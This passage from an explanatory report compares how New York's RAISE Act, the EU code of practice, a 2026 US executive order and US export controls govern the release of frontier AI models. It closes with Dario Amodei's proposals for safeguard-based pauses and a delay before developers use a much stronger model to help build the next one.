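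New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to an if-then commitment. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. The company still sets the thresholds and makes the first judgement, but the European Commission can challenge that judgement. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the underlying AI Act requires every provider of a model covered by the code to assess and reduce serious risks. The maximum fine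 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, which would outweigh the $400 million saving in the example if the company expected to be caught.

In the US, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed their return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

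The withdrawal showed that a government can stop a release within days, whatever the developer's policy allows. But developers have little to guide them in preparing safeguards when the standard is unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying it consistently. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

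| Measure | Must the developer publish a plan? | Does it require safeguards at a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, and follow it | Only those in the developer's own plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Only those in the developer's own plan |
| EU code of practice | A framework for the regulator, with public summaries where needed | Yes, at risk levels the developer defines |
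| US order of June 2026 | No | No, it offers voluntary early access |
| US export controls | No | No public threshold, but the government can force a withdrawal |

Amodei wants the US to go further. CyberScoop reports that he would rather block the training and release of models that lack matching safeguards than limit computing power, because blocking them would give companies a reason to build the safeguards sooner. He suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is necessary, so that the decision isn't left to the company that would lose money by pausing. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which it can abandon at any time.
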